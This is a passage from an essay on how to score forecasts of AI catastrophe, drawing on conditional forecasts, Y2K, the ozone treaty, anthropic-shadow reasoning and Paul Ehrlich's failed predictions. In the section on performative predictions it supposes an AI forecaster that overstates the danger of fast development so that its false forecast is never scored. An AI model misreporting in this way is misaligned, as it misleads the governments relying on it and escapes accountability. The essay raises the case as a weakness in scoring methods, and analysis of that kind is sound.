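If the system does not arrive, her 45% gets the same score with or without a slowdown, but the evidence about her forecast differs. Suppose a sceptic agrees with her about the chance of a slowdown but gives the system a 10% chance either way. After a year with no slowdown and no system, the likelihood ratio between her and the sceptic is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, so a reader who began undecided between them should now give her a 31% chance of being right. After a year with a slowdown and no system, the ratio is 1, so the reader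 has learned nothing about which of them was right. Someone who never checks for a slowdown gets a ratio of 0.61, which understates the evidence against her if there was no slowdown and wrongly counts against her if there was one.

Under the log score, her mark for the slowdown and her mark for the system add up exactly to her mark for the combined outcome, because −ln(0.7 × 0.4) = −ln 0.7 − ln 0.4. Splitting a forecast into a condition and a consequence therefore doesn't penalize an honest forecaster or spare a careless one, provided she states both probabilities.

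Forecasts that share a condition are easy to compare. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If he means 45% and Lifland's group means 55%, a year with no slowdown and no system would give a likelihood ratio of 0.82 for the group's forecast against his, which is only weak evidence in his favour. He also wrote that he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028, and that outcome would count against both forecasts.

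### Warnings that change what happens

A warning can lead people to prevent what it warned of. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing whenever a forecaster puts the chance of a large outbreak above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens, so every number the forecaster could announce is wrong. A pair of conditional forecasts, one for an outbreak with distancing and one for an outbreak without it, can be right, because the announcement changes only which of the two applies. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures separately for each level of emissions.

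The AI Futures Project is trying to prevent the condition its own forecast depends on, which is that companies keep racing to build superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in 2025 with one ending in which companies race and another in which they slow down, and said that they were not recommending anything. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios's *First look* (2026), and its November update calls for an industry-wide pause. Anyone who believed the forecast and feared the result would probably do the same. If the campaign succeeds, nobody will find out whether superintelligence would have arrived in 2027 without it.

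This creates a weakness that proper scoring does not fix. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who finds traffic jams on Route A hard to predict. By falsely announcing a bad jam there, she can send every driver to Route B, where she predicts well, and her false forecast is never scored. In a numerical version, an event has a 50% chance under one action and 25% under another, and the decision-maker picks whichever action the forecaster rates higher. If she is honest, he picks the first and she expects a Brier score of 0.25. If she understates the first as 20%, he picks the second and she expects a better score of 0.19.

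An AI forecaster could do the same by overstating the danger of building quickly. If she persuaded governments to stop, the overstatement would never be scored. Even an honest forecaster's good score under the policy governments chose doesn't test what she claimed would happen under the other.

Some remedies exist for smaller decisions. A scorer can give extra weight to the scores of forecasts about an action that people rarely choose, but this works only if there was a real chance of either action whatever the forecaster announced, and governments will not choose at random whether to pause AI development. A scorer can also pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, but this fails if a bad decision leaves nobody alive to pay her. Some Covid-19 forecasters kept to short horizons, over which policy had little time to change the result. For AI, forecasts of a few months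 come closest to this, since a treaty could hardly take effect so quickly.

### The year 2000 problem

The Y2K computer problem is the best-known case in which people who gave a warning took credit when little went wrong. Early programmers stored only the last two digits of the year to save expensive memory, so a program might read 2000 as 1900.

Forecasts of what would follow varied widely. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported an expert estimate that 1% to 3% of embedded systems, the chips inside equipment such as lifts and alarms, would fail. It put the number of installed chips as high as 25 billion. Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether it would be "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, as quoted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. In February 1999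 his committee called it "a worldwide collective crisis" in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Some people expected civilization to collapse and stored water and canned food. By the end of 1999, however, governments were telling the public to expect only minor disruption.

The Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on Y2K repairs. Other estimates ran from $134 billion to $225 billion for the United States and from $320 billion to $500 billion for the whole world. These figures come from the Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The committee found no serious disruption anywhere, though Medicare payments arrived late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, a spy satellite system worked badly for a time, emergency phone lines had trouble in several places, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange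 had an outage. It also found that the predicted failure rate for embedded chips fell during testing from 2–3% to 0.001%. With 25 billion chips, this reduced the expected number of failures from at least 500 million to about 250,000.

The lack of trouble in the United States does not by itself show whether the money was well spent, because people who thought the repairs essential expected them to work, and people who thought them wasteful expected no trouble anyway. The countries that prepared little are more informative because the two sides expected different outcomes there.

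Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and work there covered only critical systems. In November, a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Most of Eastern Europe did almost nothing to prepare. All these countries had as little disruption as the United States. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) concluded that most of the spending had been wasted and that most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke.

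The Senate committee admitted that the small number of Y2K problems reported abroad was "somewhat surprising" and offered four explanations. Outsiders had known little about how far other countries relied on computers. Countries that started late did more in the last two months than anyone had noticed, using what others had learned, and some simply set their computers' clocks back. Multinational companies had repaired their foreign sites and pushed their host countries to prepare. Staff also stood by to run things by hand. *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, in Deseret News, reports that Bennett added another explanation, that many people abroad were too embarrassed to report their problems. He had some evidence, since 32 countries officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had found many.

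These explanations partly account for the lack of reported failures, but they also weaken the original warning. If a country could copy other people's work in two months, or turn back its clocks, the problem was easier to manage than the forecasters had said. Quiggin asked why Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, should not have copied Italy. He also noted that countries relying on old software should have had the most trouble, which undermines the argument that unprepared countries were safe because they were less advanced. Any failures that went unreported cannot have been catastrophic.

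A second comparison is American small businesses, which officials had worried about but few of which reported failures after 1 January 2000. In surveys taken before then, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. So the fault was common, and people usually fixed it without much difficulty.

The forecasts could also be tested early. The consultancy Gartner expected about 35% of failures to happen in 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year, and 65% in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, so Quiggin took zero as the best estimate for 2000, which is a slightly too strong conclusion. If six critical failures had been due in 2000, Gartner's proportions imply about three in 1999, and the chance of seeing none would have been roughly 4%. If Gartner had the timing right, the 1999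 record was therefore fairly strong evidence against dozens of critical failures in 2000, but it could not exclude one or two.

The comparisons count heavily against the forecast that severe disruption would follow unless everyone made thorough repairs. They are weaker evidence about the large American systems that did get thorough repairs, because no country left comparable systems entirely unrepaired. Quiggin is also not a neutral judge, having argued in newspaper columns before 2000 that the danger was exaggerated. Quiggin wrote in a later article, *Y2K*, that 25 years had changed few minds and that almost no serious peer-reviewed research had weighed the costs of the repairs against their benefits.

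### The ozone layer

Governments also acted on scientists' warnings about the ozone layer, and in that case there is much better evidence that the action was needed. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Researchers discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in the 1980s. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting CFCs, took effect in 1989.

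*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Stolarski and colleagues, 2009) simulates a world in which governments never regulated CFCs and production grew by 3% a year, about half the growth rate of the early 1970s (Live Science, *Earth's Future*). In the simulation, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020. By 2065 nearly two-thirds is gone (Carlowicz, 2009, *New simulation shows consequences of a world without Earth's natural sunscreen*), the Antarctic hole lasts all year, and there is a second hole over the North Pole.

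Nobody can observe that world, but Newman's group could check the model against the real one. According to NASA Earth Observatory, measurements of ozone-destroying chemicals match the model run that includes the treaty and its later amendments, and are well below the run without them. Laboratory work had established the chemistry separately, and the ozone layer had already thinned by the time governments acted. The least certain part of the simulation is the assumed 3% growth rate in CFC production. If production had levelled off without a treaty, ozone loss would have been smaller and slower.

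The evidence about what would have happened without preparation came from places that made few repairs in the case of Y2K, and from a tested mechanism and damage measured before the treaty in the case of ozone. A pause in AI development would offer little evidence of either kind. An uncontrollable system that emerged in one country would also endanger countries that had paused, so a world with no takeover would contain no unprepared country to compare. Researchers also have no early, partial form of AI takeover to measure, as they did with thinning ozone. Supporters and critics could keep disagreeing about a successful pause for as long as the two sides of the Y2K dispute have.

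### Which exemptions are legitimate

Because the evidence afterwards may be so thin, most of the work has to happen beforehand. A forecaster can fairly claim that a forecast is void if it meets three requirements:

- she stated the condition before the date;
- an outsider can tell whether the condition held without relying on her judgement;
- she gave a probability for the condition, so that a scorer can mark that even when the rest is void.

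The AI Futures Project's forecast clearly meets the first requirement. Whether outsiders can judge the condition depends on what "substantial" means. If one company held back a model for three months while its rivals carried on, some readers would call that a slowdown and others would not. It would help if the group settled such cases before 2027 ends. The word "deliberate" is more helpful. If progress slows because research gets harder or chips run short, the forecast still counts and is scored as wrong. A judge should therefore look for decisions, such as laws, agreements or announced halts, because slow progress alone could be mistaken for a deliberate slowdown.

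The sentence stating the group's forecast gives no probability of a slowdown, so readers who want an overall chance for 2027 have to supply their own. Christiano gave slightly more information with his conditional forecast of a 50% chance of AI takeover within three years. He said he did not expect the condition to hold, which puts its probability below 50%.

The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", is a forecast that is harder to score. "It" means superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares state the condition openly but give no date for it, so a scorer has no set period over which to judge how likely it was to be met.

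An outsider would also struggle to say when the condition had been met. If people built a very capable system and survived, a defender could reply that it was not really superintelligent, or that its makers had used new methods. Survival should not count as proof that the system fell short, because then nothing could refute the claim. Forecasters can avoid this problem by defining the system by what it can do, for example that it outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks, naming the methods that would count as new, and saying how soon extinction would follow. Those details would make a false claim easy to refute. Someone who gave extinction a 95% probability under the condition would get a Brier score of 0.90 if the system arrived and everybody lived.

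The Senate committee's claim to have averted the Y2K crisis fails for a different reason. Its final report described its 35 hearings and hundreds of letters as contributions to the nation's success, but Bennett had not made his warning conditional on a failure to repair. In June 1998 he said that every American organisation might fix its own computers "and still have major problems", and he gave no probability for either a bump in the road or a recession. Quiggin noticed that this protected the people who called for repairs, because they could always credit the repairs if nothing went wrong.

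Campaigners against AI development may likewise claim credit if 2027 passes without catastrophe. Scoring depends on whether a slowdown happened, regardless of who caused it. If companies paused for commercial reasons, a forecast that assumed no slowdown would be void, even though the campaign had achieved nothing. If the campaign worried millions of people but no company or government changed its plans, the forecast would still count. To claim credit, campaigners would need further evidence that they caused the slowdown, such as a government citing the campaign when passing a law.

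A conditional forecast can be scored if the forecaster states the condition in advance. Critics sometimes object that the forecaster can always say the condition failed, but that is true only of someone who thinks of the condition afterwards. The invented forecaster with the 60%, 10% and 30% scores badly if there is no slowdown and no system. If there is a slowdown, her 60% is not scored, but her 30% chance of a slowdown gets a Brier score of 0.49. If she gave each year an independent 30% chance of a slowdown, five in a row would have had a probability of 0.24%, and her readers should conclude that she does not understand when slowdowns happen. A pause in 2027 would probably last into 2028, so once the first has happened she ought to give a higher figure for the second year.

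The objection is stronger when a forecaster attaches a dramatic prediction to a condition she considers very unlikely. A forecaster who says that catastrophe is certain if companies abandon all safety work, and that there is a 2% chance they will, has committed herself to only a 2% risk by that route. Readers should judge her by that 2% figure. If she never states it, they cannot tell whether she expects the condition to hold.

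## Whether survival is evidence when only survivors can look back

A reader who trusts a catastrophe forecast a little less after each year without a catastrophe is treating her own survival as evidence. Some philosophers and astronomers think this is a mistake. They argue that a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to look back, so anyone able to look back will see a past without one, however great the danger was.

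Some outcomes leave nobody to observe them, and philosophers call the resulting distortion in the evidence an observation selection effect. They often explain it with a fishing net. If the holes in the net are six inches wide, it catches only longer fish, so the catch doesn't show how many smaller fish are in the pond.

### The anthropic shadow

Geologists estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt and asteroids strike by counting the traces of past eruptions and impacts. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that these counts underestimate how often the worst disasters happen, because scientists can study only a planet whose history allowed scientists to appear.

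Their simplest model covers one stretch of the past. A disaster has a probability P of happening in that stretch, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. People are around today either because no disaster happened (probability 1 − P) or because one happened and they survived (probability PQ). Someone who knows only that she exists should therefore give a past disaster the probability

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

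If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to 1 in 11, or about 9%, which understates the true chance by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as the disaster gets deadlier. For events certain to wipe out humanity, Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

The anthropic shadow is the set of pasts that would have left nobody alive to look back on them. A past in which an asteroid 100 kilometres across hit the Earth in the last million years would be in it. Geologists have found no crater from such an impact, but there would be no geologists if it had happened, so on this view the missing crater doesn't show that such asteroids are rare.

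The anthropic shadow may also undermine an argument that particle accelerators are safe. Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out in 1983 that cosmic rays with far more energy than accelerators can reach have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years without setting off a collapse of the vacuum, which would have destroyed both. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody could have observed such a collapse, so the fact that none has happened should not reassure us.

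An example with two hypotheses makes the disagreement plain. Suppose people about to enter a dangerous period think it equally likely that the danger has a 50% chance of killing everyone and that it has a 1% chance. Everyone survives. Ordinary updating weights each hypothesis by the chance it gave to survival, so the probability of the high-risk hypothesis falls to

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.99) = 34%

On a strict reading of the shadow argument, anyone who looks back is certain to find that humanity survived, whichever hypothesis is true. That finding is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the probability of the high-risk hypothesis stays at 50%. The two methods' estimates differ more if the danger returns.

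| Dangerous periods survived | High-risk hypothesis, ordinary updating | High-risk hypothesis, strict shadow argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 34% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% |

After ten periods without extinction, someone who updates in the ordinary way puts the chance of extinction in the next period at about 1%, while someone who follows the shadow argument still puts it at about 25%.

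### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie argued that a person's own survival can need explaining. In his example, fifty expert marksmen fire at a condemned man and all fifty miss. Leslie thought the man should suspect that they meant to miss, and that it would be a poor answer to say that if they had hit him, he wouldn't be there to wonder about it.

In 2004 the philosopher of science Elliott Sober gave a respectable defence of the poor answer, that a prisoner's survival gives him no evidence that the firing squad meant to spare him. Sober was attacking the argument that somebody must have designed the universe because its physical constants suit life. He argued that living things could never observe constants that rule out life, so observing constants that allow it does not favour design over chance. Likewise, if the prisoner observes anything after the volley, he will observe that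 he is alive, whether the squad meant to kill him or to spare him, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A bystander could have seen a corpse, so for the bystander the fifty misses are strong evidence of a plot to spare the prisoner. Sober allowed that the prisoner might reach the same conclusion from other information.

Weisberg (2005) argues in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* that the prisoner's inference is plainly correct and that Sober was confused about which information counts as background. The prisoner knew before the volley that he was alive, so he can take that for granted. He did not know that he would survive it, and his survival was very unlikely if the squad meant to kill him. Sober's view also has the odd result that the prisoner and the bystander could share every fact about the shooting and still be required to disagree about it.

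The view that survival is not evidence also leads to bad decisions. Suppose there are two sealed devices, one with a 50% chance of killing whoever presses its button and the other with a 1% chance. A man picks one at random, presses the button and survives, then must press a button again. If he has learned nothing from surviving, he should not care whether he keeps the same device or switches. But people who keep the same device survive both rounds about 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for people who switch. An outsider betting on who will live would therefore back those who treat their survival as evidence and keep the same device.

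Sober later granted that timing can matter. He wrote that if the physical constants could change from moment to moment between values that allow life and values that would end it, the fact that they kept allowing life might arguably favour design.

The prisoner is an easy case, though, because he was alive before the shots. Nobody alive today existed before the supervolcanoes and asteroids that might have prevented human life, so a defender of the anthropic shadow can accept the argument about the prisoner and still claim that the distant past is different.

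### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) considers the harder case, in which there is some chance of a supervolcanic eruption before each generation on Earth, and each eruption has a known chance of ending all life. Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations, counts the past eruptions to estimate how often they happen. Jill lives safely on Mars and studies the Earth through the same records. Unlike Jack, she could have found that all life on Earth had ended.

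Thomas asks what evidence Jack has that Jill lacks. Both know that Jack and Jill exist, and both know the Earth's whole history, including how many eruptions there were and that life survived them all. Jack also knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill", but neither fact is any more probable under one eruption rate than another. Jill can clearly use the Earth's survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, so Jack can too. It doesn't matter that Jack could not have found otherwise, because he and Jill have the same relevant facts.

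The fishing net example seems to count against this, but Thomas thinks people read too much into it. If the woman knew that somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its big holes would be good evidence that the pond had no small fish, even though she could not have caught a small one. What she should believe depends on everything she knows, including how the net came to have its holes. Jack likewise has to ask what he can learn from the existence of a late generation for him to belong to.

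Thomas accepts part of the shadow argument. Survivors do tend to find fewer past eruptions than the true rate predicts, which is where the factor of 5.5 comes from. But surviving a long time is also evidence that the rate is low, and he shows that the two effects cancel. Suppose Jack knows that nine in ten eruptions are fatal, and he finds exactly one eruption in eleven periods. He is comparing two hypotheses, that the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

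- Life would survive all eleven periods with a probability of 0.14% if the chance is 1 in 2, and 39% if it is 1 in 11. Survival favours the lower rate by 281 to 1.
- Among histories in which life survived, exactly one eruption occurs 39% of the time if the chance is 1 in 2, and 10% of the time if it is 1 in 11. Given survival, the count favours the higher rate by 3.9 to 1.

Together, these favour the lower rate by 72 to 1, the same ratio Jack would get if he ignored extinction and treated the eruptions like heads in a series of coin tosses. Someone who looks only at the count given survival will think that a record of 1 in 11 points to a true rate of 1 in 2. Thomas compares this to a doctor who reads a test result without asking how common the disease is.

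He applies the same reasoning to events that would certainly kill everyone. A person who sees a coin land tails a thousand times should be confident that its chance of heads is close to zero. Likewise, people whose planet has gone a thousand generations without a fatal event should be confident that the chance of one in any generation is close to zero. On this view, Hut and Rees's argument about cosmic rays was legitimate.

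### What one's own existence is evidence for

Thomas's argument assumes that if Jack knows the chance of an eruption is 10%, then before looking at the record he should be 10% confident that one occurred, even though eruptions affect how many people ever live. Some theories of how to reason from one's own existence conflict with this assumption. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes the two best known.

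Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if someone had picked her at random from a larger group of observers. It is difficult to decide who belongs in that group, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Under the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis gains support if it makes her existence more likely, usually because it implies that more people exist. Critics object that this assumption leads to the "presumptuous philosopher", who is confident that the universe is crowded merely because a crowded one would have had more chances to produce him.

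*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* shows that the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions agree about what survivors should believe in a simple model of the Cold War. In the model, the risk that a cold war ends in extinction is either 99% or 10%, with equal prior odds. A billion people live before the war, and another billion live after it if there is no extinction. Before anyone knows the outcome, the self-sampling assumption puts the probability of the high risk at 50%, and the self-indication assumption puts it at 44% because worlds with an extinction contain fewer people. For someone living after the war, both assumptions give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the low risk. They give different answers only when the histories that fit a person's evidence contain different numbers of people.

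The anthropic shadow can return if there are many planets. Imagine a case in which a great many inhabited planets face the same danger, with equal numbers of people living on each before and after it. Some planets will then have survivors whether the 50% or the 1% hypothesis is true.

| How a survivor reasons about her own existence | Chance that the risk was 50% |
|---|---|
| Self-sampling, one planet | 34% |
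| Self-indication, one planet or many | 34% |
| Self-sampling, many planets, from everyone who ever lives | 40% |
| Self-sampling, many planets, only from people who live after the danger | 50% |
| Her existence after the danger is a given | 50% |

To get the full shadow, then, she must either compare herself only with people who live after the danger or treat her own existence as guaranteed. The narrow comparison group is hard to justify, since the question is what fraction of the planets got through and it excludes everyone on the planets that did not. Brewer and colleagues propose multiplying the probability that someone exactly like her exists by the probability of picking her out of the whole group. In this example, their rule gives 34% with one planet and 40% with many. They argue that the choice of group makes no real difference as long as it is large enough for the question.

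The deeper dispute is whether to take one's own existence as given. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), a paper on quantum physics, frames this as whether a world with life in it is evidence or is "simply conditioned on from the beginning". Someone who always conditions on their own existence can consistently defend the anthropic shadow, but must also accept that the man with the device learns nothing from surviving. I think few people would accept that if they had to press the button again.

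Ćirković, who led the work on the anthropic shadow, cannot easily avoid the 34% figure for a single planet by choosing between the two assumptions. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, he judged the arguments for the self-indication assumption flawed or inconclusive, but rejecting it leaves self-sampling, which gives the same figure.

### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Humanity's own record offers a practical test of how large the distortion could be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including ones nobody has thought of. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of lasting t years is

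e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Surviving that long would be at least a million times less likely with an annual extinction rate above 1 in 14,000 than with a rate close to zero, and at least ten times less likely with a rate above 1 in 87,000. Counting from the first members of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the second figure to 1 in 870,000.

The paper also tests whether a selection effect could have skewed its bounds. Perhaps only a species that has lasted a long time can develop science, date its own fossils and calculate a bound. The paper models this step in four ways. If the step can happen by chance at any time, the bounds move by less than a factor of two, even when it is expected to take billions of years. The 1 in 87,000 bound becomes about 1 in 53,000. The shift is small because, under a high extinction rate, the few species that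 developed science would have done so quickly. If species typically lasted only a thousand years, those few would look back on about a thousand years of history instead of 200,000.

The bias becomes severe only if developing science takes a fixed or nearly fixed time. If no species could do science before about 200,000 years, every scientist would look back on a long past, whatever the risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model as overconfident. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 485 million (they give 1 in 200 million). Someone who thinks humanity was that lucky has to explain why it could not instead have been lucky enough to develop science early. People in parts of Africa were making advanced tools and art as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour was widespread in Europe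 and western Asia, so the pace of development varied.

They also checked the bound against evidence that does not depend on human survival. Fossil estimates put the extinction rate of mammal species at no more than about 1 in 560,000 a year, and *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. The eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago is a harder case, because Ćirković and colleagues cite it as a near-extinction that may have left only about a thousand people. But people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most of humanity's closest ape relatives show no population collapse at that time. If humanity had survived Toba only by extraordinary luck, other species should have suffered more.

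Thomas thinks the correction was unnecessary, because surviving long enough to become scientists is evidence of a low rate even on the fixed-time model. He makes the same objection to an earlier calculation by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, who used the Earth's late formation to limit the rate of vacuum collapse without relying on survival. Their method implies that such events are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart, at 95% confidence. Thomas gets 4.5 billion from survival alone. So for these natural risks, whether survival counts as evidence changes the estimate by less than a factor of two.

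Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, expects a larger effect. He thinks the shadow could shorten the Earth's habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred, though at least millions of years would remain. He worries mainly that a natural disaster may be overdue, so a surprisingly small human action could trigger it.

The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined since prehistory, so it doesn't apply to nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which are too new. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if only 0.1% of nuclear wars ended in extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious bound. Applying the formula and standard that produced the 1 in 87,000 bound to the 81 years since 1945 excludes only extinction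 rates above 2.8% a year.

### Applying this to forecasts of AI catastrophe

The shadow argument in its original form has little to correct in AI forecasts, because no long record exists for AI. Ćirković and colleagues wrote about frequencies that scientists estimate from the geological record, and none of the autumn 2026 forecasts rests on such a frequency. Some people still use a version of the argument as an excuse, saying that a decade without catastrophe would prove nothing because nobody would be around to observe the other outcome.

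People who read a forecast when it is made are in the prisoner's position before the shots, and can say in advance what they expect to see. Hubinger and a sceptic give them different chances of being alive in 2036, so a peaceful 2036 favours the sceptic by the usual likelihood ratio. These readers already existed before the quiet decade, so they can make this update without settling the dispute about planets and reference classes.

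Selection does cause real trouble for scoring. Suppose a forecaster knows that a judge will score her only if somebody survives. She thinks extinction has probability q and announces p. Her expected Brier score is then

(1 − q)p²

because the case in which she would have earned credit for a high figure never gets a score. She does best by announcing zero, whatever she believes. The Brier and log scores, which normally reward honesty, stop doing so for extinction. Survivors can still use a forecaster's stated probabilities to decide how far to trust her, but a contest that ranks people only by how they score in quiet periods will always favour the lowest numbers. It follows too that any list of past extinction forecasts contains nothing but failures.

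Most of the outcomes the forecasters fear would leave people alive to observe them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates four outcomes: a disaster from which people recover, an irreversible collapse of civilization, a permanent loss of human power, and extinction. Only extinction removes every human observer. Christiano's figures are for takeover, and Shlegeris's 20% includes wars and the release of bioweapons, many of which would have survivors.

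This limits how much the shadow could matter even if Thomas is wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives AI takeover a 10% chance in some period and thinks half of all takeovers would kill everyone, while a sceptic gives takeover practically no chance. If the period passes without a takeover, ordinary updating gives a likelihood ratio of 0.90 for the forecaster against the sceptic. Someone who counts only the futures with survivors would divide 0.90 by 0.95, the forecaster's probability that anyone survives, and get 0.947. A reader who started at 50% would end up 47% confident in the forecaster by the first method and 49% by the second.

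Survivors may still not recognise what has happened to them, as with Mowshowitz's point of no return, and even after a visible disaster they might not know whether its effects are permanent. These problems make such forecasts harder to score, but they aren't selection effects.

Smaller accidents are the best answer to the anthropic shadow, because they leave witnesses. Most nuclear wars would also leave survivors, so if the risk had been very high, we would be more likely to be living after one. For AI, suppose a forecaster expects a serious accident with 50% probability each year and thinks one such accident in ten would kill everyone. A sceptic puts the yearly probability at 5% and agrees about the share that would kill everyone. After five years with no accident, ordinary updating gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.04 for her forecast relative to the sceptic's. Counting only futures with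 survivors gives about 0.05, which is still strong evidence against her forecast.

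## What past failed predictions of catastrophe show

Famines and wars leave survivors who can check whether predictions of them came true, whereas nobody would be left to confirm a prediction of extinction. Critics of AI forecasts mainly cite the failed predictions of the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and of writers who expected a nuclear war. How much these failures count against a forecast about AI depends on what the earlier forecasters said and how fairly the examples were chosen.

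### Ehrlich's famines

Ehrlich, a butterfly researcher at Stanford University, published *The Population Bomb* in 1968. He and his wife Anne wrote it in three weeks of evenings, and it sold 3 million copies, according to Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* (2026). He wrote in the prologue that the battle to feed humanity was over, and that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" during the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* reprints the passage.

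In 1970, Paul Ehrlich predicted that within ten years "at least 100-200 million people per year will be starving to death", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn't*. The same year he warned that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", meaning that the planet would become completely unable to keep people alive, according to a New York Times article that the Pulitzer Center republished.

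Ehrlich was less definite elsewhere. In the spring of 1970 he told Playboy that air pollution "could very easily lead to massive starvation in the United States" within two decades, perhaps within five years. He also thought there was still time, "not much, but enough to turn things around". Within two years he had made a flat prediction of famine, a claim about what could happen that no outcome could refute, and a warning that people might still save themselves.

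Famines did kill people in the 1970s, in Bangladesh and Ethiopia among other places, but nowhere near hundreds of millions. Reason reports that the world's death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 per 1,000 in 2023, while the population grew from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion. It also reports that the food supply per person rose by more than a third, largely because farmers adopted modern methods.

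Ehrlich's forecast can't be defended by saying that warnings like his encouraged those improvements, in the way that campaigners credit repairs for the quiet start to the year 2000. He had already allowed for "any crash programs", which would include better farming.

Ehrlich's most mocked prediction is that England would not exist in the year 2000. Econlib (2015) quotes a New York Times report that he called the odds of this "fair". Ehrlich remembered saying that he would bet on it. If he meant an even chance, his Brier score for England is 0.25. His unqualified prediction of famine scores 1, the worst possible, although it sounds less silly.

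### The bet on five metals

In October 1980 Ehrlich made a bet with Julian Simon, an economist who believed that human ingenuity would overcome shortages. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $1,000 worth of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the inflation-adjusted price of the basket rose over ten years, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would pay Simon. The price fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

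Reason concludes that the basket's price fell by more than half, but Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re-examined*, put the fall at 36% after inflation. The two figures are probably in different dollars. American consumer prices rose by about 57% from 1980 to 1990, so a loss of $360 in 1980 dollars is about $570 in 1990 dollars, close to the amount on the cheque.

Simon might have been lucky in the decade he bet on. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) replayed the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007, using the same five metals. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 periods, with an average return of 10.5%, and the 1980s were among his fifteen worst. Over 25-year periods, he would have won 59.0%.

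These percentages are less reliable than they look because periods that start a year apart share nine of their ten years, so the 98 periods amount to only about ten separate decades. An earlier check that Kiel and colleagues cite found that Simon would have won in five of ten decades, and also over the century as a whole. Pooley and Tupy extended the data to 2019 and found that Simon would have won 69.9% of the time if war years are left out. Wars raise metal prices for reasons unrelated to scarcity, but so do cartels and booms, which they kept in. According to Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet*, Simon always admitted that he could lose.

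The outcome of Simon and Ehrlich's bet on metal prices was weak evidence about scarcity. Metal prices were only a proxy for what the two men disagreed about, which was whether people would be worse off. If prices had a 35% chance of falling over the decade under Ehrlich's view of resources and a 55% chance under Simon's, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.6 in Simon's favour, and a reader who began undecided would end up 61% confident in him. The absence of the famines Ehrlich predicted is far stronger evidence against him, because he had said they were certain.

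The measure chosen to stand in for a forecast can decide who wins a bet on it. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon fifteen new bets on measures such as fertile cropland per person, and he refused them all. He compared the offer to betting on the condition of a running track when the argument was about how fast the athletes would run. In Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, Bryan Caplan, the economist who later bet against Yudkowsky, describes a 2021 study of these bets. It found that over the proposed ten years Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call.

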